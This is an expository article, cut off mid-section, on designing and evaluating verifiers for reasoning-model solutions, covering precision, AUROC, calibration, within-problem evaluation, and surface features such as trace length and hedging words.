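# Designing verifiers for reasoning models when right and wrong answers look alike

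## What a verifier must do, and how to measure it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such models solve many hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, but they still make mistakes, and a wrong solution often reads much like a correct one. A verifier is any procedure that takes a problem and a proposed solution and, without access to the reference answer, returns a score or verdict on whether the solution is correct. Examples include a suite of unit tests for code, a second language model that judges the solution, and a majority vote over many attempts at the same problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, points out that all of these accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and that their mistakes tend to coincide, so if one judge accepts a plausible wrong answer, the next usually does too.

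The generator is the reasoning model whose outputs need checking. A trace is the reasoning it writes in one attempt at a problem, ending in an answer. The pass rate is the share of its attempts that are correct, either on one problem or across a set of problems.

In a simple word problem, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 3 pens in every box are broken, and the shop sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much money it takes in. One trace runs 8 − 3 = 5, 5 × 12 = 60, 60 × 2 = 120. Another runs 12 − 3 = 9, 9 × 8 = 72, 72 × 2 = 144. Both traces use every number in the problem, apply the same operations in the same order, and make no arithmetic errors. The answer of $144 is wrong because the second trace subtracts 3 broken pens from 12 boxes, which amounts to throwing out three whole boxes and selling every pen in the other nine. To tell which answer is right, a verifier has to connect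 the numbers with the things they count, or use evidence from somewhere else.

Most studies, including *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), judge correctness by the final answer alone. This makes labels objective and easy to produce, but it also counts flawed reasoning as correct when the final answer is right. For example, a trace with the steps 8 + 2 = 10 and 10 × 12 = 120 would count as correct even though its steps add pens to dollars and leave out the breakages.

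A gate is a verifier plus a threshold and an action: accept the solution, reject it, have the generator retry, or pass the case to a person. Suppose a verifier scores the 120 solution 0.9 and the 144 solution 0.6. A gate that accepts scores of 0.8 or higher accepts 120 and stops 144. With the same verifier and a threshold of 0.5, the gate accepts both.

### From error rates to precision

At a fixed threshold, two rates describe the verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. If it accepts 90 of 100 traces that reach 120 and rejects 70 of 100 that reach 144, its TPR is 0.9 and its TNR is 0.7.

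Someone who sees only the solutions a verifier accepts wants to know what share of them are right. This share is called precision. Coverage is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts.

Precision depends on the pass rate as well as on the verifier. Let 1,000 solutions arrive from a generator with a pass rate of 0.8. Of the 800 correct ones the gate accepts 720, and of the 200 incorrect ones it accepts 60. Precision is 720/780, or 92%, at a coverage of 78%. Now let the pass rate be 0.2. The gate accepts 180 of the 200 correct solutions and 240 of the 800 incorrect ones, so precision is 180/420, or 43%, at a coverage of 42%. The verifier is the same in both cases, and in the second most of what it accepts is wrong. In general, with pass rate p,

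precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)),

and the denominator is the coverage.

The same relation is easier to use in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR), which here is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The odds therefore rise from 4:1 to 12:1 at a pass rate of 0.8, and from 1:4 to 3:4 at a pass rate of 0.2. For 95% precision, the odds must reach 19:1, so a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 needs a TNR of 0.81 when the pass rate is 0.8 and about 0.988 when it is 0.2.

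The same arithmetic applies to detectors of fabricated citations, except that they flag errors, so their precision is the share of flags that are justified. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, puts a realistic rate of fabricated entries at about 2%. At that rate, the best independent detector has a precision of only about 16%, so a person checking its flags would find that roughly five of every six flagged references are sound. Changing the rate between 1% and 5% greatly affects how useful the detectors are, but it leaves their ranking almost unchanged because the ranking depends on the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate.

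TPR and TNR also vary. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers recognise correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and that errors by strong generators are harder to catch than errors by weak ones. A precision figure therefore applies only to the generator and problem set used to measure it, and changing the problems can shift the pass rate and both error rates at once.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure how much a verifier adds by subtracting the generator's pass rate from the verifier's precision. They call the difference verifier gain. The verifier above gains 12 percentage points at a pass rate of 0.8 and 23 points at 0.2, so it helps more at the lower pass rate, even though the solutions it accepts there are less likely to be correct. Verifier gain can also be used to predict the improvement from drawing solutions repeatedly until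 the verifier accepts one. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, Lu and colleagues found that the predicted gain tracked the measured gain, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three.

More attempts cannot lift the result above the precision. For a single problem, Iyengar proves that if the system draws N solutions and submits a random one of those accepted, its chance of being right is

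(precision) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given solution. On a problem with pass rate 0.2, the verifier above gives a 40% chance of success after five draws and stalls at 43% however many follow. Meanwhile the chance that at least one draw is correct climbs from 67% at five draws to 99% at twenty. (Papers on repeated sampling call this last quantity "coverage", a different sense from the one used here.) The correct solution is almost always somewhere in the pile, and the verifier cannot reliably pick it out.

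### Ranking and calibration

Many verifiers return a score, which is later compared with a threshold to accept or reject a solution. The usual measure of how well scores separate correct from incorrect solutions is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots TPR against 1 − TNR as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct solution scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the AUROC is the average of TPR and TNR, so the verifier of the last few paragraphs has an AUROC of 0.80 at either pass rate, even though its precision is 92% at one and 43% at the other.

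AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score, or squeezing them all between 0.97 and 0.99 in the same order, leaves it unchanged. This is useful for some purposes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' self-reported confidence may rise and fall with correctness even if its values are on the wrong scale.

Calibration concerns the scale. Scores are calibrated if, among solutions that score 0.8, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the solutions into bins of similar scores, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

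ECE = Σ (nᵦ/n) · |mean score in bin b − share correct in bin b|,

where nᵦ is the number of solutions in bin b and n the total. The Brier score is simpler, the mean of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better for both.

A verifier can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tests models on specialist examination questions and case descriptions. Microsoft-Decision-1's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.811, but its ECE was 0.331, and anyone who took those probabilities at face value would have trusted far too many answers. Probabilities that are too low cause a different problem, because people then review right answers unnecessarily. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were slightly too low in the same tests, with ECEs of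 0.049 and 0.062. A threshold of 0.90 would have sent 37 of its Spanish answers and 45 of its English ones to a person, though only three and four of those, respectively, were wrong.

A verifier can also fail in the opposite way, by being calibrated but useless. Suppose it gives every solution the generator's average pass rate of 0.8. Then 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct and the ECE is zero, but 120 and 144 get the same score. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on an image classifier with 85% accuracy by replacing each confidence with the average accuracy on a held-out sample. ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 on a scale of 100, lower than with any standard recalibration method they compared, while the Brier score, computed over all image classes, worsened from 22.73 to 27.51. They recommend that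 any report of calibration error include a score like the Brier score, which a forecaster can minimise only by stating the true probabilities. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, give the same warning about ECE for models that score partial solutions.

### Telling problems apart and telling answers apart

A verifier can have a good AUROC, a low ECE and a low Brier score while ignoring the solution. For example, a generator might make ten attempts at each of 100 problems, with a pass rate of 0.9 on the 50 easy ones and 0.1 on the 50 hard ones. A verifier that recognises only the type of problem could score every solution to an easy problem 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.1. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5.

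Its AUROC over all solutions together, the pooled AUROC, is 0.90. If we draw a correct and an incorrect solution at random, the probability that the correct one comes from an easy problem and the incorrect one from a hard problem is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the verifier ranks these pairs correctly. With probability 0.18 both come from problems of the same type and tie, and since ties count half, this adds 0.09. In the remaining 0.01 the correct solution comes from a hard problem and the incorrect one from an easy problem, and the verifier ranks them wrongly. But all ten solutions to any single problem get the same score, so the within-problem AUROC, which compares only solutions to the same problem, is 0.5. The pen problem would presumably be an easy one, and 120 and 144 would both score 0.9.

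Pooling hides this because so few of the comparisons involve a shared problem. There are 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions, which make 250,000 pairs. Each problem contributes nine pairs of its own, 900 in all, or 0.36%. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general identity:

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-problem AUROC),

where λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. If the verifier suddenly ordered every same-problem pair correctly and changed nothing else, its pooled AUROC would rise from 0.900 to 0.902. With one attempt per problem, a common design, λ is zero and the pooled figure contains no information at all about telling answers apart.

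Four invented verifiers, all applied to these 1,000 solutions, show how far the measures can come apart.

| Scores given | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 on easy problems, 0.1 on hard ones | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 to correct solutions, 0.85 to incorrect ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
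| Easy problems: 0.3 if correct, 0.2 if not. Hard problems: 0.9 if correct, 0.8 if not | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The verifier in the bottom row would look broken in any pooled evaluation, although it always picks the right answer from a set of attempts at one problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) describes the effect as related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses inside each group. When easy and hard test sets are pooled, two methods can even rank in the opposite order from their ranking on every separate set.

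Real data come close to the invented case. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the results of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This predictor uses neither the trace nor the text of the question, yet it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Papers report 0.79 to 0.95 for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One such probe fell from 0.849 pooled to 0.496 within problems. Iyengar measured a smaller gap, 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks, for a verifier of software fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues.

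In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well a score tells easy problems from hard ones. They averaged the scores of all attempts at each problem, then computed how often the problem with the higher pass rate also had the higher average. They applied this measure, which they call the cross-question C-index, to four measures of token-level certainty, meaning how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on particular next words or word pieces. For all five models they tested, every certainty measure told easy problems from hard ones better than it told right answers from wrong ones.

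Which ability matters depends on the use. Choosing among several answers to one problem requires only ranking them correctly. Calibration is irrelevant there, as Park and colleagues note, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the choice the same. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual measures can be misleading for this purpose. Nine models rated their own solutions, and the ratings were used to weight a vote among the answers. When the models rated themselves with a plain 0 or 1, the calibration error after rescaling was only 0.005, but the correct answer outscored an incorrect one to the same question in just 52.2% of pairs. Weighting by these ratings matched the accuracy of an unweighted vote with 10% fewer samples. Using the probability the model gave to the rating "1" had a higher calibration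 error, 0.030, but ordered 62.3% of the pairs correctly and saved 46% of the samples.

A system that can abstain, answering some problems and handing the rest to a person, can gain a lot from problem-level information alone. In the invented population, a gate that accepts only solutions to easy problems raises precision from 50% to 90%, at a coverage of 50%. But a score that depends only on the problem cannot raise precision above the pass rate on the easiest group. To reach 95%, the verifier must distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. Anyone who sets the threshold by reading the score as a probability also needs the score to be calibrated.

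The same holds for deciding how many attempts to sample. Park and colleagues calculate that, at a pass rate p, it takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, to have a chance C that at least one is correct. For a 99% chance at a pass rate of 0.1, that means 44 attempts. If a verifier overstates the pass rate as 0.3, the formula gives only 13, and the chance that at least one of them is correct is about 75%. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their probe was well calibrated but weak within questions, at about 0.65, so they used it to state confidence and chose answers by other means.

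Retrying after a rejection depends on both abilities, and pooled precision overstates the precision of the answers it produces. With one attempt at each of the 100 problems, half of all solutions are correct, and the formula gives the verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 a precision of 75%. If the system retries until something passes, every problem ends with an accepted answer, including the hard ones, where the verifier would mostly have rejected a single attempt. Precision is 96% on an easy problem and 25% on a hard one, for an average of 61%. The limit that Lu and colleagues give for repeated sampling, convergence to the verifier's precision, therefore holds for a single problem or for problems of equal difficulty, but precision on a mixed set falls below it.

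### The ceiling that lucky guesses impose

Multiple-choice tests further limit AUROC. Suppose the pen problem came with four options: 96, 120, 144 and 192. A generator guessing at random would choose 120, the correct answer, a quarter of the time. The grader would mark those guesses correct, although the generator's output may contain nothing that distinguishes them from guesses of 144.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out how much this costs. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 with four options. Assume the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, so

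K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Among the correct answers, a share K/a comes from knowledge, and a perfect signal could rank all of these above every wrong answer. The remaining share, (1 − K)c/a, comes from luck, and against the wrong answers it can do no better than a coin toss. The highest attainable AUROC is

ceiling = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

Althoubi's clearest case is the model Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Agreement among the model's repeated answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.605, which looks weak partly because the ceiling was 0.735. The model's accuracy was 0.386, so K is 0.181 and 53% of its correct answers were lucky. With ten options and the same accuracy, the ceiling would be 0.91, and with an open answer, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, it approaches 1. This makes an AUROC from a four-option test hard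 to compare with one from open-ended mathematics. All sixteen combinations of model and benchmark that Althoubi checked stayed below their ceilings, the closest by 0.094.

The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options is crude, and it can make the formula's ceiling too high or too low. A model that always narrows four options to two and then picks one at random has an accuracy of 0.5. The formula gives it a ceiling of 0.83 AUROC, but the true ceiling is 0.5. Althoubi mentions this kind of partial knowledge and observes that it only lowers the true ceiling. A model that picks a tempting wrong option whenever it doesn't know the answer makes hardly any lucky guesses, so its true ceiling is higher than the formula's. The limit also applies only to signals that come from the generator's own output. A verifier that can work out for itself that the shop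 takes in $120 will accept that option however the generator arrived at it.

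## What length, wording and the order of steps reveal

A surface feature is a property of the text that a program can compute without judging whether the content is right. Examples are the length of a trace, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait", and the order of operations. The two traces for the pen problem, ending in $120 and $144, match on all three, so a score built from these features cannot separate them. Still, many studies find that surface features predict correctness, and some find that they predict it very well.

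The main reason is that problems differ in difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,500 programming, mathematics and logic problems from the success rates of 32 models, and found that models write longer traces on harder problems. Models also get harder problems wrong more often. Long traces therefore tend to be wrong more often than short ones, even if length has nothing to do with correctness on any single problem. If the invented generator described earlier always wrote 500 words on an easy problem and 5,000 on a hard one, length would predict correctness exactly as well as the verifier that recognises only the type of problem, and would be just as useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

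### Length and answer format

Althoubi measured how well length predicts correctness for eight models on five benchmarks. Two Qwen3 models count as four because each was tested with its reasoning mode on and off. The others are two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models with no reasoning training. Every model answered each of 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 solutions. Three benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) pose competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, with four and ten options respectively. A program graded the answers by exact match. This matters because a grader that compares wording can favour long or short answers, so length could appear to predict correctness when it is predicting the grader's mistakes.

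Shorter solutions were more often correct. Length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. These figures pool many problems, so they also reflect any correlation between length and problem difficulty.

Length was also a weaker signal of correctness outside MATH-500. Its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks combined for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Part of this drop comes from the makeup of those benchmarks, where 498 of the 671 problems are multiple choice. Typical lengths differ between benchmarks too. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 16,100 tokens (words or word pieces) per problem on AIME and got 72% right, compared with 9,500 tokens and 63% on GPQA-Diamond. A gate that applied one length limit to both would mostly reject AIME solutions, even though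 the model does better on AIME.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a weaker signal and explained it differently. It compared six reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from, on ten datasets of mostly multiple-choice and factual questions. Length became a useful predictor only after reasoning training, when its AUROC came within about 0.03 of the AUROC for the models' stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, length's AUROC averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 to 0.810. Adding length and stated confidence on a common scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models.

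Devic and colleagues also tested whether the link between length and correctness is an artefact of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division does not explain the link.

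Althoubi's results show that length can predict correctness without reasoning training. On MATH-500, the four reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the other four 0.878, and Gemma-3-27B had the highest figure, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted a stronger link in the reasoning models, and attributes the difference between these results and those of Devic and colleagues to answer format. Length can predict correctness only where it varies. Solutions to competition problems run from a few lines to many pages, while responses to multiple-choice questions vary much less in length. On multiple choice, Althoubi's figures are close to those of Devic and colleagues.

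Format explains most, but not all, of the gap between the two studies. Two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for free answers, and length still scored only 0.810 and 0.746 on them for OpenThinker2-32B. Format also cannot explain why length became more useful after training, since Devic and colleagues used the same datasets before and after. The results are consistent if the usefulness of length depends on how much the trace can grow with difficulty. Competition mathematics lengthens any model's output. On a factual question, a model without reasoning training probably writes about the same amount whether it is right or wrong, and reasoning training adds the variation.

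Longer traces are sometimes better. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did slightly better with them. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.5, whose F1 score, a combined measure of precision and completeness, rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 in the longest. A designer therefore has to check whether shorter or longer traces do better on the task at hand.

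### Hedging words

Counting hedging words separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than length did in OpenThinker2-32B's traces. Devic and colleagues counted "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", which occur where the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Counts of the fifty strongest forking tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length. Counting a single word gave 0.724, but that figure is inflated because they picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results. The fifty-token counts had a median correlation with length above 0.8.

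Althoubi tested whether hedging adds any information beyond a trace's length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then used regression to estimate how many hedges to expect in a trace of a given length, and subtracted that from the actual count. Suppose traces average two hedges per 1,000 words. A 3,000-word trace with seven hedges has one more than expected, and so does a 1,000-word trace with three, so both get the same score. This adjustment lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. When Althoubi fitted a combined score from six signals, including length, the weight on hedging was within 0.04 of zero for seven of the eight models.

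Hedging carries extra information on some tasks. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong traces from several reasoning models while controlling for length, problem and model. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones. On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, wrong traces instead had a higher rate of repeated five-word sequences, by 7.4 percentage points. The wording to look for therefore depends on the task. *SELFDOUBT* proposes using the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, on the grounds that a doubt matters less if a check follows it.

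### Mathematics, science and code

Chi (2026, *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text*) applied the same set of easily computed features to 31,040 solutions by a single model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Of these, 7,680 were for competition mathematics problems, 12,672 were for GPQA-Diamond science questions and 10,688 were programs for LiveCodeBench coding tasks.

Three of the five features come from the words of the trace. Chi cut each trace into 40-word windows and measured the overlap between two windows as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Continuity is the average overlap between neighbouring windows. Revisiting is the number of non-neighbouring pairs with an overlap above 0.30. Novelty measures how little each window overlaps with anything before it. The other two features use the probabilities that the generator gave to its own tokens,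 so they are not strictly surface features.

Chi trained a linear classifier on these features for each domain and tested it on held-out problems. The AUROC was 0.982 in mathematics, 0.841 in science and 0.407 in coding. Wording contributed little to the science result. Averaged over ten points in the trace, the AUROC was 0.827 with the full set of features and 0.809 with token confidence alone. The coding score is below 0.5, which means that the pattern learned on the training problems was reversed on the test problems.

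Chi then made five further checks on the coding result.

| Check | AUROC in coding |
|---|---|
| 83 features designed for code, such as number of branches and depth of nesting | 0.565 for the best one, 0.556 for the best four together |
| Pre-training on 42,000 unlabelled traces | 0.537 with 5% of the correctness labels, 0.454 with all of them |
| A small neural network in place of the linear classifier | 0.499 to 0.507 |
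| Cutting out passages where the reasoning goes in circles | 0.460 before, 0.466 after |
| A judge for code built on 19 surface features, tested on unseen problems | 0.481 |

The judge in the last row scored 0.509 on easy problems, 0.470 on medium ones and 0.515 on hard ones, all close to guessing. Chi suggests that a program's correctness depends on what happens when it runs, including loops, branches and changing variables, and that linear text shows little of this. Chi acknowledges that the checks do not establish this cause. They cover one small model and do not apply to verifiers that read and judge the content.

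*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) also found little difference in length between successful and failed coding attempts. Across all its tasks, they differed by at most one reasoning step for most models. On hard tasks, the relation between step count and success varied by model, and for one model the two were strongly correlated (0.79).

Chi's figure for mathematics, 0.982, probably reflects problem difficulty to a large extent. The classifier reached 95% of its final AUROC from only the first tenth of each trace, which can mainly show what kind of problem the model was given.

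Revisiting, the most important feature in mathematics, also depends on length by construction. A trace of n windows has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 non-neighbouring pairs, which gives 4,851 pairs for a trace of 4,000 words and 19,701 for one of 8,000. If the same share of pairs overlaps in both, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of overlapping pairs. Using only the first tenth of each trace doesn't prevent this, because that tenth is longer in a longer trace. Chi's comparison was with token confidence, which averaged 0.685, but a length-only score would have been a harder test.

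Testing on unseen problems does not remove the effect of difficulty either. It stops a classifier from memorising particular problems, but the classifier can still learn what hard problems look like. The mathematics runs amount to 64 attempts at each of 120 problems, so at most one in 120 correct-incorrect pairs comes from the same problem. Even in a test set of 24 problems, the share could not exceed one in 24. The pooled AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different problems. It also depends on which runs are in the sample. In the check on circular passages, which used a subset of runs, the mathematics score was only 0.502 before Chi cut anything.

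Difficulty is only part of the explanation. When Chi used the score to pick one of 64 answers to the same problem, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points in mathematics and 8 in science, but fell by 0.6 in coding. A score that depended only on the problem would be the same for all 64 answers, so using it to choose among them would not improve accuracy. The features therefore separate some right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, but measuring how reliably they do so would require a within-problem AUROC.

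### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, around this comparison. Ten reasoning models each wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The researchers scored each trace 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracted the problem's pass rate. They also subtracted the average trace length for that problem from the trace's length. If the traces for a problem average 3,000 words and half are right, a correct trace of 2,500 words gets a length difference of −500 and a correctness difference of +0.5. They then correlated the two differences.

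For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct in both mathematics and science, so length gives some information about correctness beyond what difficulty does. The link was clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easy ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. Most models were also more often wrong when they spent a larger share of the trace reviewing earlier work, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in mathematics.

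A third measure, the failed-step fraction, tracked correctness more consistently. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet redraw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the attempts that the generator had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in these abandoned branches, and it was lower in correct traces for all ten models and in both subjects. How early the first abandoned step came made almost no difference. They also drew 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and, for each problem, picked the answer with the lowest fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. Picking the shortest trace usually helped less, and it did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

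To test whether abandoned branches cause errors, Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers and had the generator continue from different points. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time when it continued from the end of the last failed branch, and 23.8% when it continued from just before it. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 16.5% and 27.3%. They conclude that a failed branch biases the reasoning that follows. But they selected traces that went wrong, so returning to an earlier point should help somewhat whatever the deleted passage contained. Deleting equally long passages that weren't failed branches would show how much of the gain comes from removing the failed branch itself.

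The failed-step fraction measures the share of steps the generator abandoned rather than the share it got wrong. Feng and colleagues note that a trace can end in a wrong answer even though every step counts as successful. The pen traces are an example, since neither contains an abandoned step and both have a fraction of zero.

Wang also held the problem constant, but compared different models with one attempt each, so differences between the models could affect the result. Correct traces were shorter than wrong ones on the H-ARC puzzles, and about 28% shorter on INTUIT, a test of intuitive reasoning. On Cortes, correct traces were about 36% longer when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter when the analysis included human solvers of the same problems. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to establish whether correct traces are longer or shorter there.

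*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the structure of a model's reasoning, together with its length, predicts correctness better than length alone. For each pair of steps in a trace, a language model labelled whether and how one depended on the other. A neural network then used the resulting graph, without the text, to predict whether the final answer was right.

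| Generator | Accuracy of prediction from length | Accuracy of prediction from graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 64.8% |

On GPQA questions, simple graph statistics, such as the number of steps and links, predicted correctness less well than length did. The network relied most on early planning steps when a trace was correct, and on middle steps that combine many lines of reasoning when it was wrong.

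The table pools answers to different problems. In a second experiment, Banfi and colleagues used the network to choose one of five answers to each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 54.5%. The best method that did not use the graph reached 51.6%, and a perfect choice would have reached 68.3%. Shape therefore helps to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Some of the gain may come from content, since the model that labelled the links had read the steps, and deciding whether one step follows from another is close to checking it.

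The graph was much less useful for finding the error itself. With the same kind of input, a second network identified only 7.9% of faulty steps and 7.0% of partly faulty ones. The order of steps was a weak clue, as faulty steps came before something they depended on about 7% more often than sound steps did. The trace ending in $144 would pass this check because each of its steps uses the result of the one before.

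*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted steps by type and found that those proposing a hypothesis came, on average, 47% of the way through traces with wrong answers and 35% of the way through traces with right ones. Harder problems could explain the difference, because a model may turn to new ideas after its first attempts fail.

Labels for types of reasoning can also reveal whether the answer is correct. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) includes the label "lucky guess", which it defines as a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Such a label is useful for studying traces, but a verifier cannot use it because assigning it requires knowing whether the answer is right.

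### Three tests to run first

The simplest test is a length-only baseline, which ranks solutions by number of tokens and is scored by AUROC on the same data as the proposed verifier. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports this baseline for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. Length alone averaged 0.686. A method trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.688, and one that ran each solution through the model five times reached 0.696. On that data, a new verifier with an AUROC of 0.69 would have been barely better than counting tokens.

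The next test removes length from the feature. Gjølbye and colleagues fit

feature = β₀ + β₁ · log(length) + residual,

and use the residual in place of the feature. They were studying how directly a model's internal state moves from the start of a trace to its end, measured as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. The raw figures linked harder problems to less direct paths. But longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons, and once the researchers removed length, harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic alike.

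Correcting for length by regression can mislead when many traces share the same value. For Gemma-3-12B, Althoubi's correction lowered the hedging count's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which at face value would make hedging a strong sign of a correct answer. Ties are a more likely cause. If most traces contain no hedges, subtracting the number expected from their length leaves values that depend only on length and rank those traces in reverse order of length. Since the model's short solutions are usually the correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.893 for length, the reversed ranking would score about 0.107.

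Grouping solutions by length avoids this problem. Braun and colleagues divided the solutions into ten groups of similar length, computed the AUROC in each and averaged the results. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, close to chance, as expected. The five-pass method's AUROC fell by 0.094, while that of the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions fell by only 0.015. Both corrections show what a feature adds to length, but a verifier can still use length where it helps.

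The third test, the within-problem AUROC, requires several attempts per problem and uses only problems with both right and wrong answers. With eight attempts at a pass rate of 0.9, all eight are correct 43% of the time, so a designer should expect to lose many easy problems and sample more to make up for them.

A feature can pass one of the last two tests and fail the other. A score that tracks topic difficulty may still predict correctness after controlling for length, yet fail the within-problem test because it gives every answer to a problem the same value. Length passes the within-problem test for most of the models that Feng and colleagues studied, but by definition fails once length is controlled for. To apply both controls together, one analysis can subtract each problem's average from the feature and from log length, regress the centred feature on centred log length, and check whether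 the residual still separates right answers from wrong ones.

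## Evidence from outside the written solution

When two traces match in length, wording and order of steps, a verifier can still check the content of the steps. The simplest check is to redo the arithmetic. This finds no errors in the $144 trace for the pen problem, because every equation in it is true.

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how common such errors are. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, generated traces for school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program extracted the equations from each trace, and an algebra system checked them. The algebra system found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong traces.

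### Checking a trace against itself

Hegde then built a detector that uses only the question and the trace. Its four main signals are the share of equations that are true, the overlap between the numbers in the question and those in the trace, whether the trace computes the kind of quantity the question asks for, and whether every number in a step comes from the question or an earlier step. It also uses word frequencies. Hegde trained it on 2,568 traces with known outcomes.

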